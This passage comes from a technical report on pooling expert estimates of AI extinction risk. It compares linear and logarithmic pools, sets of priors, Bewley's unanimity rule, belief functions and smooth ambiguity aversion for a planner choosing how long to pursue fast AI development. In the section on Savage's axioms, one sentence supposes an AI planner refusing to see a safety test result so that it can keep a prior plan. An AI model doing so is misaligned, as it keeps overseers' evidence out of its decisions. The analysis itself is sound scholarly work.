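| Geometric mean of odds, converted to a constant hazard | 1.8% | 21 years | 5.93 |
| Average of the experts' own best run lengths | none | 23 years | 5.88 |

The three linear versions differ little, and the planner would lose almost nothing by using the crudest. But a planner who accepts the linear pool would prefer no fast development to the 20 or 21 years that would be optimal under the median or the geometric mean of odds.

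The 21-year run depends on the planner having asked the experts whether extinction would happen within ten years. Suppose the planner instead asks for the probability that it would happen in each future year, if AI kept running, and pools those answers logarithmically. Each expert's probability for year t is proportional to e^(−δᵢt), so the fourth root of the product of the four terms is e^(−δ̄t), where δ̄ is the average hazard. The result is a constant hazard of 0.85 percent and a run of 6.0 years. With the same experts and formula, changing only the list of outcomes gives the shortest run in the table instead of one of the longest.

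### Why the highest estimate dominates the linear pool

When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the linear pool mostly reflects the highest one. The pessimist's 26 percent, divided by four, contributes 6.5 of the pool's 7.5 percentage points. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows how the pooled ten-year probability changes when one expert revises their estimate.

| Change in the panel | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
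|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Sceptic says 1 in a million | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Sceptic says zero | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Pessimist says 50% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

If a sceptic becomes a thousand times more confident, the linear planner's run lengthens by about two weeks, while the run of a planner who uses the geometric mean of odds lengthens from 21 years to 38. If the sceptic says zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the others think, so one overconfident expert is enough to keep that planner from ever stopping. Likewise, if one expert says 100 percent, the combined probability is 100 percent, unless another expert says zero, in which case the formula is undefined.

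The weights also matter a great deal. If the planner halves the pessimist's weight to 12.5 percent and divides the remaining weight equally among the other experts, the linearly pooled probability drops to 4.4 percent and the run nearly doubles, to 13.4 years. A planner who finds the pessimist unconvincing can lower that expert's weight and still have a coherent set of probabilities. The median and the geometric mean of odds also reduce the pessimist's influence, but they don't require anyone to justify doing so.

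A planner who followed the pessimist would stop at once. Switching from the geometric mean of odds to the linear pool shortens the run by 14 years, and switching from the linear pool to the pessimist's recommendation shortens it by another 7. An ordinary average therefore already provides some of the caution that people might expect from ambiguity rules, and the choice of pooling method behind a panel's reported "pooled" risk of 2 percent may matter more than the choice of whether to pool.

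### Averaging decisions instead of probabilities

A planner might also average the run lengths the experts would choose, which for the four experts gives 23 years. This resembles pooling their probabilities, but each expert's run length is best if that expert is right, and it takes no account of what would happen if the planner followed it and the expert was wrong. The sceptic's 49.6 years adds more than 12 years to the average, although by the pessimist's probabilities a run of that length would probably end in extinction. Judged by the linear pool, 23 years is the worst result in the table of run lengths.

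Economists make this substitution when they run a model many times with different parameters and average the answers. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call this an averaged sensitivity analysis. Each run resolves all uncertainty before the first period, so the planner knows the true parameters and never has to hedge. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), also studying climate policy, formally set out the shortcomings of this method, then build a model whose planner decides without knowing the true parameters.

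The best-known estimate of how much to spend on AI safety is an average of this kind. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and carries a single risk of extinction, which falls as society spends more on prevention. He doesn't know the size of the risk, how much of it money could remove or how effective the spending would be, so he gives each a range. The risk without any spending, for example, lies anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. He then draws 10 million random combinations and finds the best level of spending for each, which averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. The best level is zero in 33.1 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. If the range for the risk extends to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

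The 8.1 percent is the average spending across draws of the model's parameters, where the planner in each draw knows the risk. Jones gets 15.8 percent by setting every parameter to its central value and solving the model once. A planner who had to choose one level of spending without knowing which draw was true would choose a little under 11 percent, by this report's calculation from Jones's equations. All three figures use the same model and the same beliefs about its parameters.

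These spending levels also need caution because Jones's March 2025 draft seems to compare a cost spread over the whole decade with a value of life measured in single years. In the central case, spending 15.8 percent of national income a year for ten years costs more than one and a half years of income and lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the remaining life of an average person at about 120 years of consumption by then, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 of a year's income, a quarter of what it costs. His broader argument doesn't rely on this comparison. If people would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, as official values of life imply, then even a modest chance of extinction justifies spending a good deal.

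### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

The choice of pooling method has already caused an argument over real estimates of AI risk. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the health economist Froolow, was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey broke catastrophe into six steps, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. The steps include developers having strong incentives to use it, safe systems being harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and some unsafe system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7 percent probability of catastrophe.

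Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. Their geometric mean of odds is about 1.6 percent, and their ordinary average is about 9.7 percent. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3 percent would cause a major shift in its direction, so the choice of average determined whether the survey should have changed the fund's mind. In the worked example, treating 1.6 and 9.7 percent as ten-year risks would give runs of 22 and 4 years, respectively.

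The artificial forecasts are mostly low because one sceptical answer out of six is enough to make the product small, and no other answer can exceed 100 percent to make up for it. About half are below 3 percent, while about 1 in 20 is 50 percent or more. Froolow emphasizes this spread more than the 1.6 percent figure, and concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that the risk is very high if we don't.

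The survey has several weaknesses that affect both averages. Someone worried about one step is likely to be worried about the others, and drawing each answer from a different person breaks that link. When Froolow asked the respondents directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2 percent. Odds can't handle certainty, so Froolow changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent, which makes a respondent who said 99.9 percent count as more certain than one who said 100. If the computer drew the six answers independently, the ordinary average of the results should be near 18.7 percent, not 9.7, and the essay doesn't explain the gap.

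People who favour the geometric mean of odds say that the linear pool throws away information. If an outsider puts an event at 10 percent and an insider with good evidence puts it at 1 in 1,000, the linear pool with equal weights gives about 5 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0 percent. If the insider's estimate were 1 in 10,000 instead, the linear pool would stay at about 5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.3 percent. That drop seems a fair response to much stronger evidence. But the insider is known to have good evidence in this example, and a planner who knew that would give the insider more weight under any formula.

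The main objection concerns decisions. Suppose a planner must choose between a certain payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which one expert puts at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. The gamble is worth about 25 under the linear pool and about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, so the planner accepts it under the first method and refuses it under the second. If the doubtful expert says one in a billion instead, a planner using the geometric mean of odds would refuse the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Yet as far as the planner knows, the expert who said 10 percent still has an even chance of being right.

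*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that probabilities are bounded and log odds aren't, so a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds arbitrarily far. A reader of the essay replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10, so the linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look worth buying. This is a good objection to equal weights when the planner has strong reason to think one estimate is nonsense. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that the pessimist's estimate is similarly unfounded.

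The experts' numbers alone are sometimes not enough to determine the right combined probability. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the first two are asked for the probability that the third has the highest card. If both say 50 percent, neither has the king, so the true probability is 100 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example in which two experts start from a shared prior, collect independent evidence, and both arrive at 25 percent. If they started at 50 percent, each found evidence against, and the combined estimate should be 10 percent. If they started at 10 percent, each found evidence in favour, and the combined estimate should be 50 percent. With AI extinction risk, people disagree about the starting point as much as about the evidence.

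A planner could treat each expert's opinion as evidence and update on it. *Support for Geometric Pooling* reports that when the experts share a prior, no linear pool that gives every expert positive weight can match the result of this updating, except in trivial cases. This counts against linear pooling when experts share a model but have different evidence. The experts on the AI panel seem more like people with rival models, as do those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where discussion hardly reduced the disagreement. If the planner thinks that one of several models is roughly right but can't tell which, the laws of probability require averaging the models' probabilities.

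Even then, the planner should work out the consequences under each expert's estimate and average those, rather than average the probabilities first. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution will collapse at 10 percent and 0.1 percent. The linear pool is 5.05 percent, which implies an expected lifetime of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But the experts' own figures imply 10 years and 1,000 years, so if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years. The planner is unlikely to choose a pooled probability that gives this answer. The order of averaging also explains the difference between the 7.2-year and 6.0-year runs in the worked example.

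### Whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over

The strongest evidence for the geometric mean of odds is that it has predicted better than the linear pool and the median. It beat both in a 2014 comparison by Satopää and colleagues, which used answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. These differences are small. All three methods gave more weight to recent forecasts, and that weighting made a larger difference. Without it, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, worse than the weighted linear pool.

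The geometric mean of odds may outperform the linear pool partly because it usually gives a more extreme probability, which helps when forecasters are underconfident, as Metaculus forecasters were until about 2020. Nobody can check whether people who estimate extinction risk are underconfident or overconfident, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if extinction happened.

There is also little evidence about which pool works best when experts differ by a factor of 260, as the sceptic and the pessimist do. The two pools typically differ by less than 3 percentage points when individual probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent. The Metaculus comparison used only forecasts between 1 and 99 percent, which excludes the sceptic's 0.1 percent. In an older experiment on general knowledge questions, with individual probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, the pools did about equally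 well.

Accuracy scores are also a poor guide to how much an error matters here. If the true ten-year risk were 1.8 percent, a planner who forecast 7.5 percent would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.003, and forecasting 1.8 percent when the true risk was 7.5 percent would worsen it by the same amount. But the two errors have unequal consequences for the planner. By the linear pool's probabilities, a 21-year run is worse than no run, while by the geometric mean's probabilities, a 7-year run still captures most of the possible gain.

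## Keeping the experts' probabilities as a set

Every formula in the previous section combines the four experts' estimates into one probability curve. A planner could instead keep all four curves, which economists call a set of priors, and look for a pace of development that makes sense given all of them. Many economists think a rational planner shouldn't need a set of priors, because anyone who chooses consistently already behaves as if they held a single probability curve.

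### Savage's case for a single probability

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that people whose preferences meet six conditions choose as if they maximised expected utility, with one probability for each event. He derived the probabilities from the choices instead of assuming they exist, so the result covers events that can happen only once as well as rolls of a die. By this argument, a planner who meets the conditions has a probability for extinction even if they have never stated it.

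The most disputed condition is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, illustrate it with a horse race. If horse A wins, one bet gives you a trip to Paris and the other a trip to London. If A loses, you go to Rome either way. If you choose the Paris bet, you should still choose it when both bets replace Rome with Los Angeles. Similarly, when two safety programmes would lead to the same future if powerful AI never arrives, what that future looks like shouldn't affect which programme a planner prefers.

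The principle is hard to dispute on its own, but together with the other conditions it requires the planner to assign an exact probability to every event, however poor the information. People who avoid betting on the urn with an unknown mix of colors in Ellsberg's experiment violate the principle.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that people who break it make choices they would be embarrassed by. They call a choice rational if the person would still stand by it after hearing it analysed, without learning any new facts. One of their examples uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Before the draw, a player can pay 3 points for a side bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the player bets on black or red, and wins 10 points for the right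 colour.

Suppose the player dislikes ambiguity and judges each plan by the worst possible mixture. Without the side bet, betting on black is worth 3.3 points on average whatever the mixture, while betting on red could be worth nothing, so black is better. With the side bet, a plan to bet on red wins with any red or yellow ball, which is worth 6.7 points on average, or 3.7 after the fee. The player therefore pays, and bets on red if the ball isn't yellow. If the fee had been 4 points, the player would have kept the money and bet on black. The urn, the news and the two final bets are the same in both cases, yet the player's choice depends on the fee, a sunk cost that introductory economics courses teach students to ignore.

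The player could avoid this by reconsidering after hearing that the ball isn't yellow and betting on black in both cases. But players who reconsider abandon their best plan, and in a variant of the example they end up with fewer points whatever the ball's colour. A player who foresees the change of mind can prevent it by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. An AI planner in that position might refuse to see the result of a safety test, because seeing it would mean abandoning a plan that looked best beforehand.

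Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid betting on Ellsberg's ambiguous urn out of a habit that works well elsewhere. It is wise to avoid the bet you know less about when another person may have fixed the odds, but nobody has fixed them in an experiment. Caution about AI may still be justified if this explanation is right. Nobody is fixing the odds of extinction, but a planner may have good reason to distrust the estimates, because some of the people who make them work for companies that profit from fast development, and others have built careers on warning about the risk.

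The criticism applies only to rules that drop the sure-thing principle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exempt the unanimity rule, described below, which drops a different condition. In *Rejoinder* (2009), they also accept that the Bayesian method, which requires a single prior, doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

### When one number claims too much

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that a person can satisfy the axioms and still hold beliefs that don't fit the evidence. They imagine seeing a poster for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites", words that could refer to enzymes or to the grammar of an ancient language. The axioms allow any probability that all cydophines are abordites, including 72.3 percent, but picking a number arbitrarily and then acting on it doesn't look rational.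 The axioms even allow someone to be certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the medical evidence. They require a person's choices to fit together, which Gilboa and colleagues call internal coherence, but they don't require external coherence, which means that beliefs also fit the evidence.

When there is too little evidence to support one number, a planner can't fully satisfy both demands. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a government considering war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The government's experts disagree about whether the weapons will be ready within a year, and it would go to war if the probability were 90 percent but not if it were 20. If the government adopts 90 percent just to have a number, it has a poor justification for starting a war. It could instead keep the peace unless there is good reason not to, or plan for the worst case. The first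 option favours whatever already exists, and the second breaks the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

They add that a government never learns how the option it rejected would have turned out. Savage's framework requires the decision maker to compare options across complete descriptions of the world, each giving the result of every possible policy. People can do this for three colours of ball, but it is much harder for AI, because humanity will develop it at one pace and never see what would have happened at another.

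Heal and Millner apply the argument to models that nobody can check, such as models of the economy under climate change. Analysts can combine many election polls into one good forecast because past elections show which pollsters to trust. Climate-economy models have no comparable record. The world has warmed too little for the effect on growth to stand out, and a model that fits the last century may still be wrong about the next. Heal and Millner accept Savage's approach for private decisions, and for public ones where the stakes are small or the probabilities are well established. Where plausible models are hard to check, disagree widely and concern the future of humanity, they consider it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" to act as if one distribution were known. They also accept that a person can reasonably keep Savage's conditions and invent some probabilities to stay consistent.

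A follower of Savage can reply that the planner still has to choose a pace. In the worked example, anyone who stops after 7.2 years acts exactly like someone who is sure of a constant hazard of 0.75 percent a year. The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that a person need not believe a number that would justify their choice. People can also choose for other reasons, such as a moral objection to imposing a risk on others.

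The weights are invented, and they matter a great deal in the worked example, where halving the pessimist's weight nearly doubles the linear pool's run. The experts' estimates don't indicate which weight is right. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections are strongest when the planner can revise the plan as news arrives, but the objection to a made-up number applies even to a planner who decides once.

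### Climate scientists who broke the axioms

Both sides of the dispute assume that each expert has a single probability. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption on 29 climate scientists in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* They asked each scientist for the values that climate sensitivity had a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Then they offered the scientists bets worth $50.

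For the middle estimate, scientists first chose between betting on red and betting on blue in an urn with 50 balls of each colour. They then chose between betting that climate sensitivity was above their own middle estimate and betting that it was below. A scientist who was indifferent within both pairs had, in effect, given all four events a probability of one half. Finally, scientists chose between betting on red and betting that climate sensitivity was above their middle estimate. If a scientist who had been indifferent in the first two choices preferred one of these bets, no single probability could explain their preferences.

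Five of the 29 scientists, or 17 percent, broke Savage's conditions in at least one of the climate bets. Nine, or 31 percent, did so in a version of Ellsberg's urn problem. Three of those nine also broke the conditions on climate, compared with two of the other 20. This suggests that a dislike of ambiguity caused the climate results, but the sample is small, and a link this strong would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. The link was clearer for bets on the high estimate, where past temperature records offer the least guidance.

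The experiment also gives some support to Savage's view, since 24 of the 29 scientists made climate bets that fit a single probability. Millner and colleagues expected more violations for quantities that scientists understand less well than climate sensitivity, which is one of the most studied numbers in the field. AI extinction has been studied far less. A similar test with AI forecasters would need bets on an event they could expect to survive, so that they could collect their winnings.

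### Building a set from a panel

The simplest set is the list of the experts' probabilities. A planner can also include every weighted average of them, which gives their convex hull. For the panel's ten-year extinction probabilities, this is the interval from 0.1 to 26 percent. The extra members make no difference under the maxmin rule. Expected utility under a weighted average of the experts' probabilities is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

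Both sets ignore how many experts hold each view. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives an example in which nine experts give an event a probability of 40 percent and one gives it 10 percent. The hull runs from 10 to 40 percent, and it would be the same if nine experts had said 10 percent and one had said 40.

Their solution is to keep a set of weights instead of choosing one weight for each expert. The planner decides which ways of weighting the experts are reasonable, and the set of priors contains the weighted average for each of them:

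set of priors = {w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, for every reasonable list of weights w}

The result is the linear pool if only one list of weights is reasonable, and the full hull if every list is, including one that gives all the weight to a single expert. Between these extremes, a planner might require that each AI expert get at least 20 percent of the weight, and therefore no more than 40 percent. The ten-year extinction probability then lies between 6.0 and 11.2 percent, by this report's calculation.

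Crès and colleagues assume that the experts and the planner all follow the maxmin rule, and show that the planner's set must have this form if the planner respects the experts' unanimous judgements in a suitable sense. The planner gets the same result by asking each expert how good a policy would be and applying the weights to the answers instead of the probabilities. Hill (2018), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, considers rules that judge a policy only by how the experts evaluate it. He finds that the rule using a set of weights is the only one of these that respects unanimity.

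Whether a planner should use one list of weights or several depends on whether they should accept Savage's sure-thing principle. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* assumes that the planner respects unanimity, and that pooling before or after new evidence gives the same result whenever the evidence doesn't favour any expert. Under these assumptions, a planner who accepts the sure-thing principle must use a linear pool, which has one list of weights, and a planner who is averse to ambiguity must use several lists.

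Neither result determines how wide the planner's set should be. According to Crès and colleagues, its width can reflect both what the planner knows about the experts' reliability and how much the planner dislikes uncertainty. An outsider can't easily tell which of these caused a cautious decision.

### Vague agreement and precise disagreement

An interval can also hide whether the experts disagree. A range of 25 to 75 percent could come from one expert who puts the probability at 25 percent and another who puts it at 75, or from two experts who both say only that it lies somewhere in that range. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, use these examples to show that a planner who keeps only the interval treats the two cases alike.

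People don't treat experts who disagree the same way as experts who share a wide range. Gajdos and Vergnaud report that Smithson found a dislike of conflicting sources among students in 1999, and that Cabantous found the same among professional actuaries in 2007. The actuaries preferred the case in which both experts gave the wide range, perhaps because they took disagreement as a sign that at least one expert was badly wrong. But two experts who share a wide range may know less than two who disagree, so the preference isn't obviously wise.

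Gajdos and Vergnaud's model gives the planner two settings, each between zero and one. Dislike of imprecision determines how much of an expert's own range the planner takes into account, and dislike of conflict determines how far the weights can shift towards the expert with the worse forecast. When there are only two possible outcomes and two experts, the planner acts on

midpoint of the range + setting × half the width of the range

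using the conflict setting if the experts disagree precisely, and the imprecision setting if they agree on a range.

The difference between conflict and imprecision can change how fast a planner chooses to develop AI. A calculation for this report uses 0.1 and 25 percent, the two groups' median extinction probabilities in the adversarial collaboration, and sets dislike of conflict at 0.5 and dislike of imprecision at 0.2. If one expert says 0.1 percent and the other says 25 percent, the planner acts on 18.8 percent. If both say "between 0.1 and 25 percent", the planner acts on 15.0 percent. Fast development broke even at 16.7 percent in the first section's example, so this planner would choose slow development when the experts disagree and fast development when both give the same range.

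If a commission of experts reports only a range, this planner can't tell which case applies. In the model with two outcomes, a planner can work from one combined range only if they dislike imprecision at least as much as conflict. The actuaries disliked conflict more.

### The unanimity rule

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the sure-thing principle and dropping another of Savage's conditions, completeness, which requires that a person can rank any two options. Under his unanimity rule, one policy is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Otherwise the planner can't rank them. Bewley also assumed inertia, which means the planner keeps the existing policy unless another is unanimously better.

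The rule can't rank fast development against slow for the panel. The pessimist's hazard is above the 1.67 percent cutoff, so the pessimist would prefer no fast development to a run of any length. The other three experts would each prefer some fast development to none. The rule excludes runs longer than 49.6 years, because all four experts prefer 49.6 years to anything longer. Every run from 0 to 49.6 years remains possible, since the pessimist would consider lengthening it worse and the sceptic would consider shortening it worse.

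Higher growth doesn't easily end the deadlock. If AI raised growth to 17 percent a year instead of 10, the pessimist would still oppose fast development. Adding optimistic experts doesn't end it either. Heal and Millner object that the rule doesn't allow the planner to prefer a policy even if 999 of 1,000 plausible distributions favour it.

A narrower set gives more guidance. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the results of applying the rule to sets of weights that give each expert a minimum weight.

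| Minimum weight for each expert | Ten-year extinction probability | Run lengths the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 26% | 0 to 49.6 years |
| 10% | 3.1% to 18.5% | 0 to 18.5 years |
| 20% | 6.0% to 11.2% | 2.7 to 9.9 years |
| 25% (equal weights) | 7.5% | 7.2 years |

If each expert must get at least 20 percent of the weight, the planner can say that a few years of fast development are better than none. If the minimum is below about 15.5 percent, the pessimist can get more than about 53 percent of the weight, and the planner can no longer say this. So the unanimity rule gives a recommendation only if the planner makes at least a rough judgement about how much weight each expert deserves, which is the kind of judgement that keeping a set was supposed to avoid.

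If the planner doesn't make that judgement, inertia keeps them on the existing course. A planner who treats the absence of fast development as the existing course never starts it. If a 30-year run of fast development is already under way, the same planner has no reason to cut it short, even though the experts and their probabilities are the same. Companies are already developing AI quickly, so someone who wants to continue can call that the default, while someone who wants to stop can say the default is a world without the risk. Bewley's rule doesn't determine which default is right.

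*Should you go with your best guess?* defends a version of this rule using the example of a campaign to pause AI. A pause could make extinction less likely by giving safety research time to catch up, or more likely by giving less careful developers an advantage. A person may be unable to say which effect is larger and unwilling to call them equal. In that case, a little more evidence, such as an open letter for a pause growing from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, shouldn't settle the matter, though it would if the person had thought the effects exactly equal. According to the essay, the edges of a set are also arbitrary, but less so than a single number.

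It suggests that people choose among the remaining options on grounds other than total consequences. In the panel example, a planner might rule out any run at all because the public hasn't agreed to the risk, which was Häggström's objection to Bostrom.

The panel shares one utility function, but people in real societies also disagree about what they want. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) address this in *Robust Social Decisions* by applying unanimity only to preferences that hold despite the imprecision in people's beliefs.

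A planner can also use the unanimity rule where it ranks the policies and apply another rule to the same set where it doesn't. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior, and as subjectively rational if the maxmin rule ranks it at least as high. Unlike unanimity, the maxmin rule can rank any two policies.

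### Belief and plausibility

A different approach asks the experts for more than a probability. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it in the policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your belief in a star, which measures the evidence for it, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6. If you guessed from the sides you had seen, you would put the probability at 1/3.

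Lohn divides each expert's view into support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 100 percent. He then takes two invented experts who support catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. Suppose they have no ignorance, so that the remaining 85 and 80 percent count as support for no catastrophe. The planner multiplies the experts' figures for each combination of views:

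- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one. Catastrophe gets 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent, which is both its belief and its plausibility because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3 percent and plausibility is 3 + 29 = 32 percent.

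The results change again if the planner treats the experts as partly or wholly ignorant.

| How the planner reads the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Only 30 percent reliable, the rest ignorance | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Only 30 percent reliable, the rest ignorance | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| No evidence against catastrophe, the rest ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

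For the die, belief and plausibility are true limits, because the share of sides with a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn warns that this doesn't always hold after combining experts who conflict. With his numbers, Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent as both the lower and the upper figure, though neither expert's estimate was below 15 percent. The rule treats the two opinions as independent pieces of evidence, and both experts think catastrophe unlikely, so their shared doubt lowers the combined estimate. As in the earlier example of experts with a shared prior, the right answer depends on the probability they started from. If they started from 50 percent, 4.2 percent is correct, but if they started from 5 percent, the answer would be about 46 percent, by this report's calculation.

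The last row of the table has the opposite problem. If one expert means that the probability is at least 15 percent and the other that it is at least 20 percent, the planner can conclude only that it is at least 20 percent. The rules give a belief of 32 percent because they again add up the experts' evidence as if it were independent. Most AI experts have read the same arguments, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives a combined belief of 5.2 percent for the two experts who are each 30 percent reliable.

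Yager's 32 percent isn't the top of the experts' range either, since neither went above 20 percent. Most of it comes from the conflict between their estimates, which the rule counts as ignorance although neither expert reported any. A planner who used 32 percent as the worst case would be preparing for a higher risk than either expert forecast.

These effects grow with the size of the panel. If the four experts in the worked example assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule puts the ten-year extinction probability at about 1 in 9 million, although even the sceptic's estimate was 1 in 1,000. Yager's rule gives a plausibility of 29 percent, higher than the pessimist's estimate of 26 percent. Both figures were calculated for this report.

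Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different answers is an important shortcoming, and he recommends the approach mainly for describing and communicating risk. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. The answers could show what a disagreement is about. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' 0.1 percent and the worried group's 25 percent could both come with a belief in catastrophe of only 0.05 percent. The groups would then disagree about how much evidence there is that AI is safe. The sceptics would assign about 50 percent support to no catastrophe, and the worried group would assign almost none, leaving nearly all of its weight on ignorance.

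## Smooth ambiguity: giving more weight to worse forecasts

The unanimity rule can't choose a run length for the panel, because one dissenting expert can block any change. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that also keeps every expert's probability separate but can rank any two policies. The planner works out a policy's expected utility under each expert's probability, passes each result through a function φ, and takes a weighted average. For a run of T years, the planner maximises

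w₁φ(EU₁(T)) + w₂φ(EU₂(T)) + … + wₙφ(EUₙ(T))

The weights add up to one. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same answer as the linear pool. If φ is concave, so that its curve flattens as expected utility rises, a fall in expected utility lowers φ more than an equal rise increases it. The planner then dislikes a policy whose value depends heavily on which expert is right.

In the example from the first section, slow development has a utility of 100. Fast development has an expected utility of 119.9 using the median sceptic's probability and 90 using the median worried participant's. If φ(x) = −1/x and both groups get equal weight, the two values of φ are −0.00834 and −0.01111. Their average is −0.00973, the same as φ for a guaranteed utility of 102.8. Averaging the probabilities gave fast development a value of 104.9, so the disagreement lowers its value by about two points.

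The function −1/x belongs to a family that the worked example uses throughout:

φ(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η)

Here η measures ambiguity aversion. Setting η to 0 gives the linear pool, 1 gives the logarithm, and 2 gives −1/x. By this report's calculation, the planner in this example switches to slow development when η exceeds about 4.9.

A concave φ also reproduces the choices Ellsberg observed, because a bet with unknown odds has a different expected utility under each probability in the set, and φ penalises that variation. The rule therefore violates Savage's sure-thing principle, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections to planners who honour sunk costs or refuse information apply to it too.

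### What the weights mean when the models are people

In the original theory, w is the planner's own belief about which probability is right. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets a different number from each, and judges how credible each expert is. The manager might put the chance that a given expert is the best informed at 20 percent, but trust that figure less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery. A concave φ represents this lower trust by making the manager more averse to uncertainty about the experts than to ordinary risk.

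The rule therefore separates the planner's beliefs about the experts (w) from how much the planner dislikes not knowing who is right (φ). In Crès and colleagues' approach, the set of weights can reflect both.

But a belief about which expert is right is hard to pin down for extinction. Klibanoff and colleagues infer this belief from how a person would bet on which probability is correct, and nobody could settle such a bet on AI. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the rule from preferences over ordinary choices. It also studies a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probability. That assumption suits a coin, which can be tossed many times, but humanity gets only one run of AI development, so a planner could never collect enough data to tell a hazard of 0.01 percent a year from one of 0.1 percent.

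*Smooth aggregation of Bayesian experts* (Stanca 2021) derives a similar formula without asking which expert is right. Each expert has a single probability and ranks policies by expected utility. Society must respect the experts' unanimous preferences but need not have a single probability. With a further condition linking society's preferences to the experts', society's value for a policy becomes a sum with one term for each expert. Adding ambiguity aversion gives a rule that resembles the smooth one. On this reading, w measures each expert's influence, and a concave φ works like a dislike of inequality, since it favours policies that no expert rates very badly.

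The panel's equal weights fit either interpretation, but whether the planner should change them depends on the interpretation. If w is a belief, the planner should lower the pessimist's weight after finding that the pessimist reasons badly. If w is an expert's share of influence over the decision, the planner might keep the weights equal out of fairness, as a committee does with votes.

### Run lengths for the panel

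We can find the best run by working out the effect of lengthening it slightly. Each expert's term changes by wφ′(EU) times the change in that expert's expected utility, where φ′ is the slope of φ, so each expert's weight in the decision is wφ′(EU). Because φ is concave, its slope is steeper where expected utility is lower, which shifts weight towards the experts with the worst forecasts.

In Jones's model each expert's expected utility is e^(−δT)u(c), and the slope of the power function is x^(−η). The adjusted weight is therefore proportional to we^(ηδT), which grows with the expert's hazard and with the length of the run. Lengthening the run changes an expert's expected utility at the rate

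e^(−δT) × [g × c × u′(c) − δu(c)]

Multiplying this by the adjusted weight, adding up over the experts and setting the total to zero gives the stopping condition:

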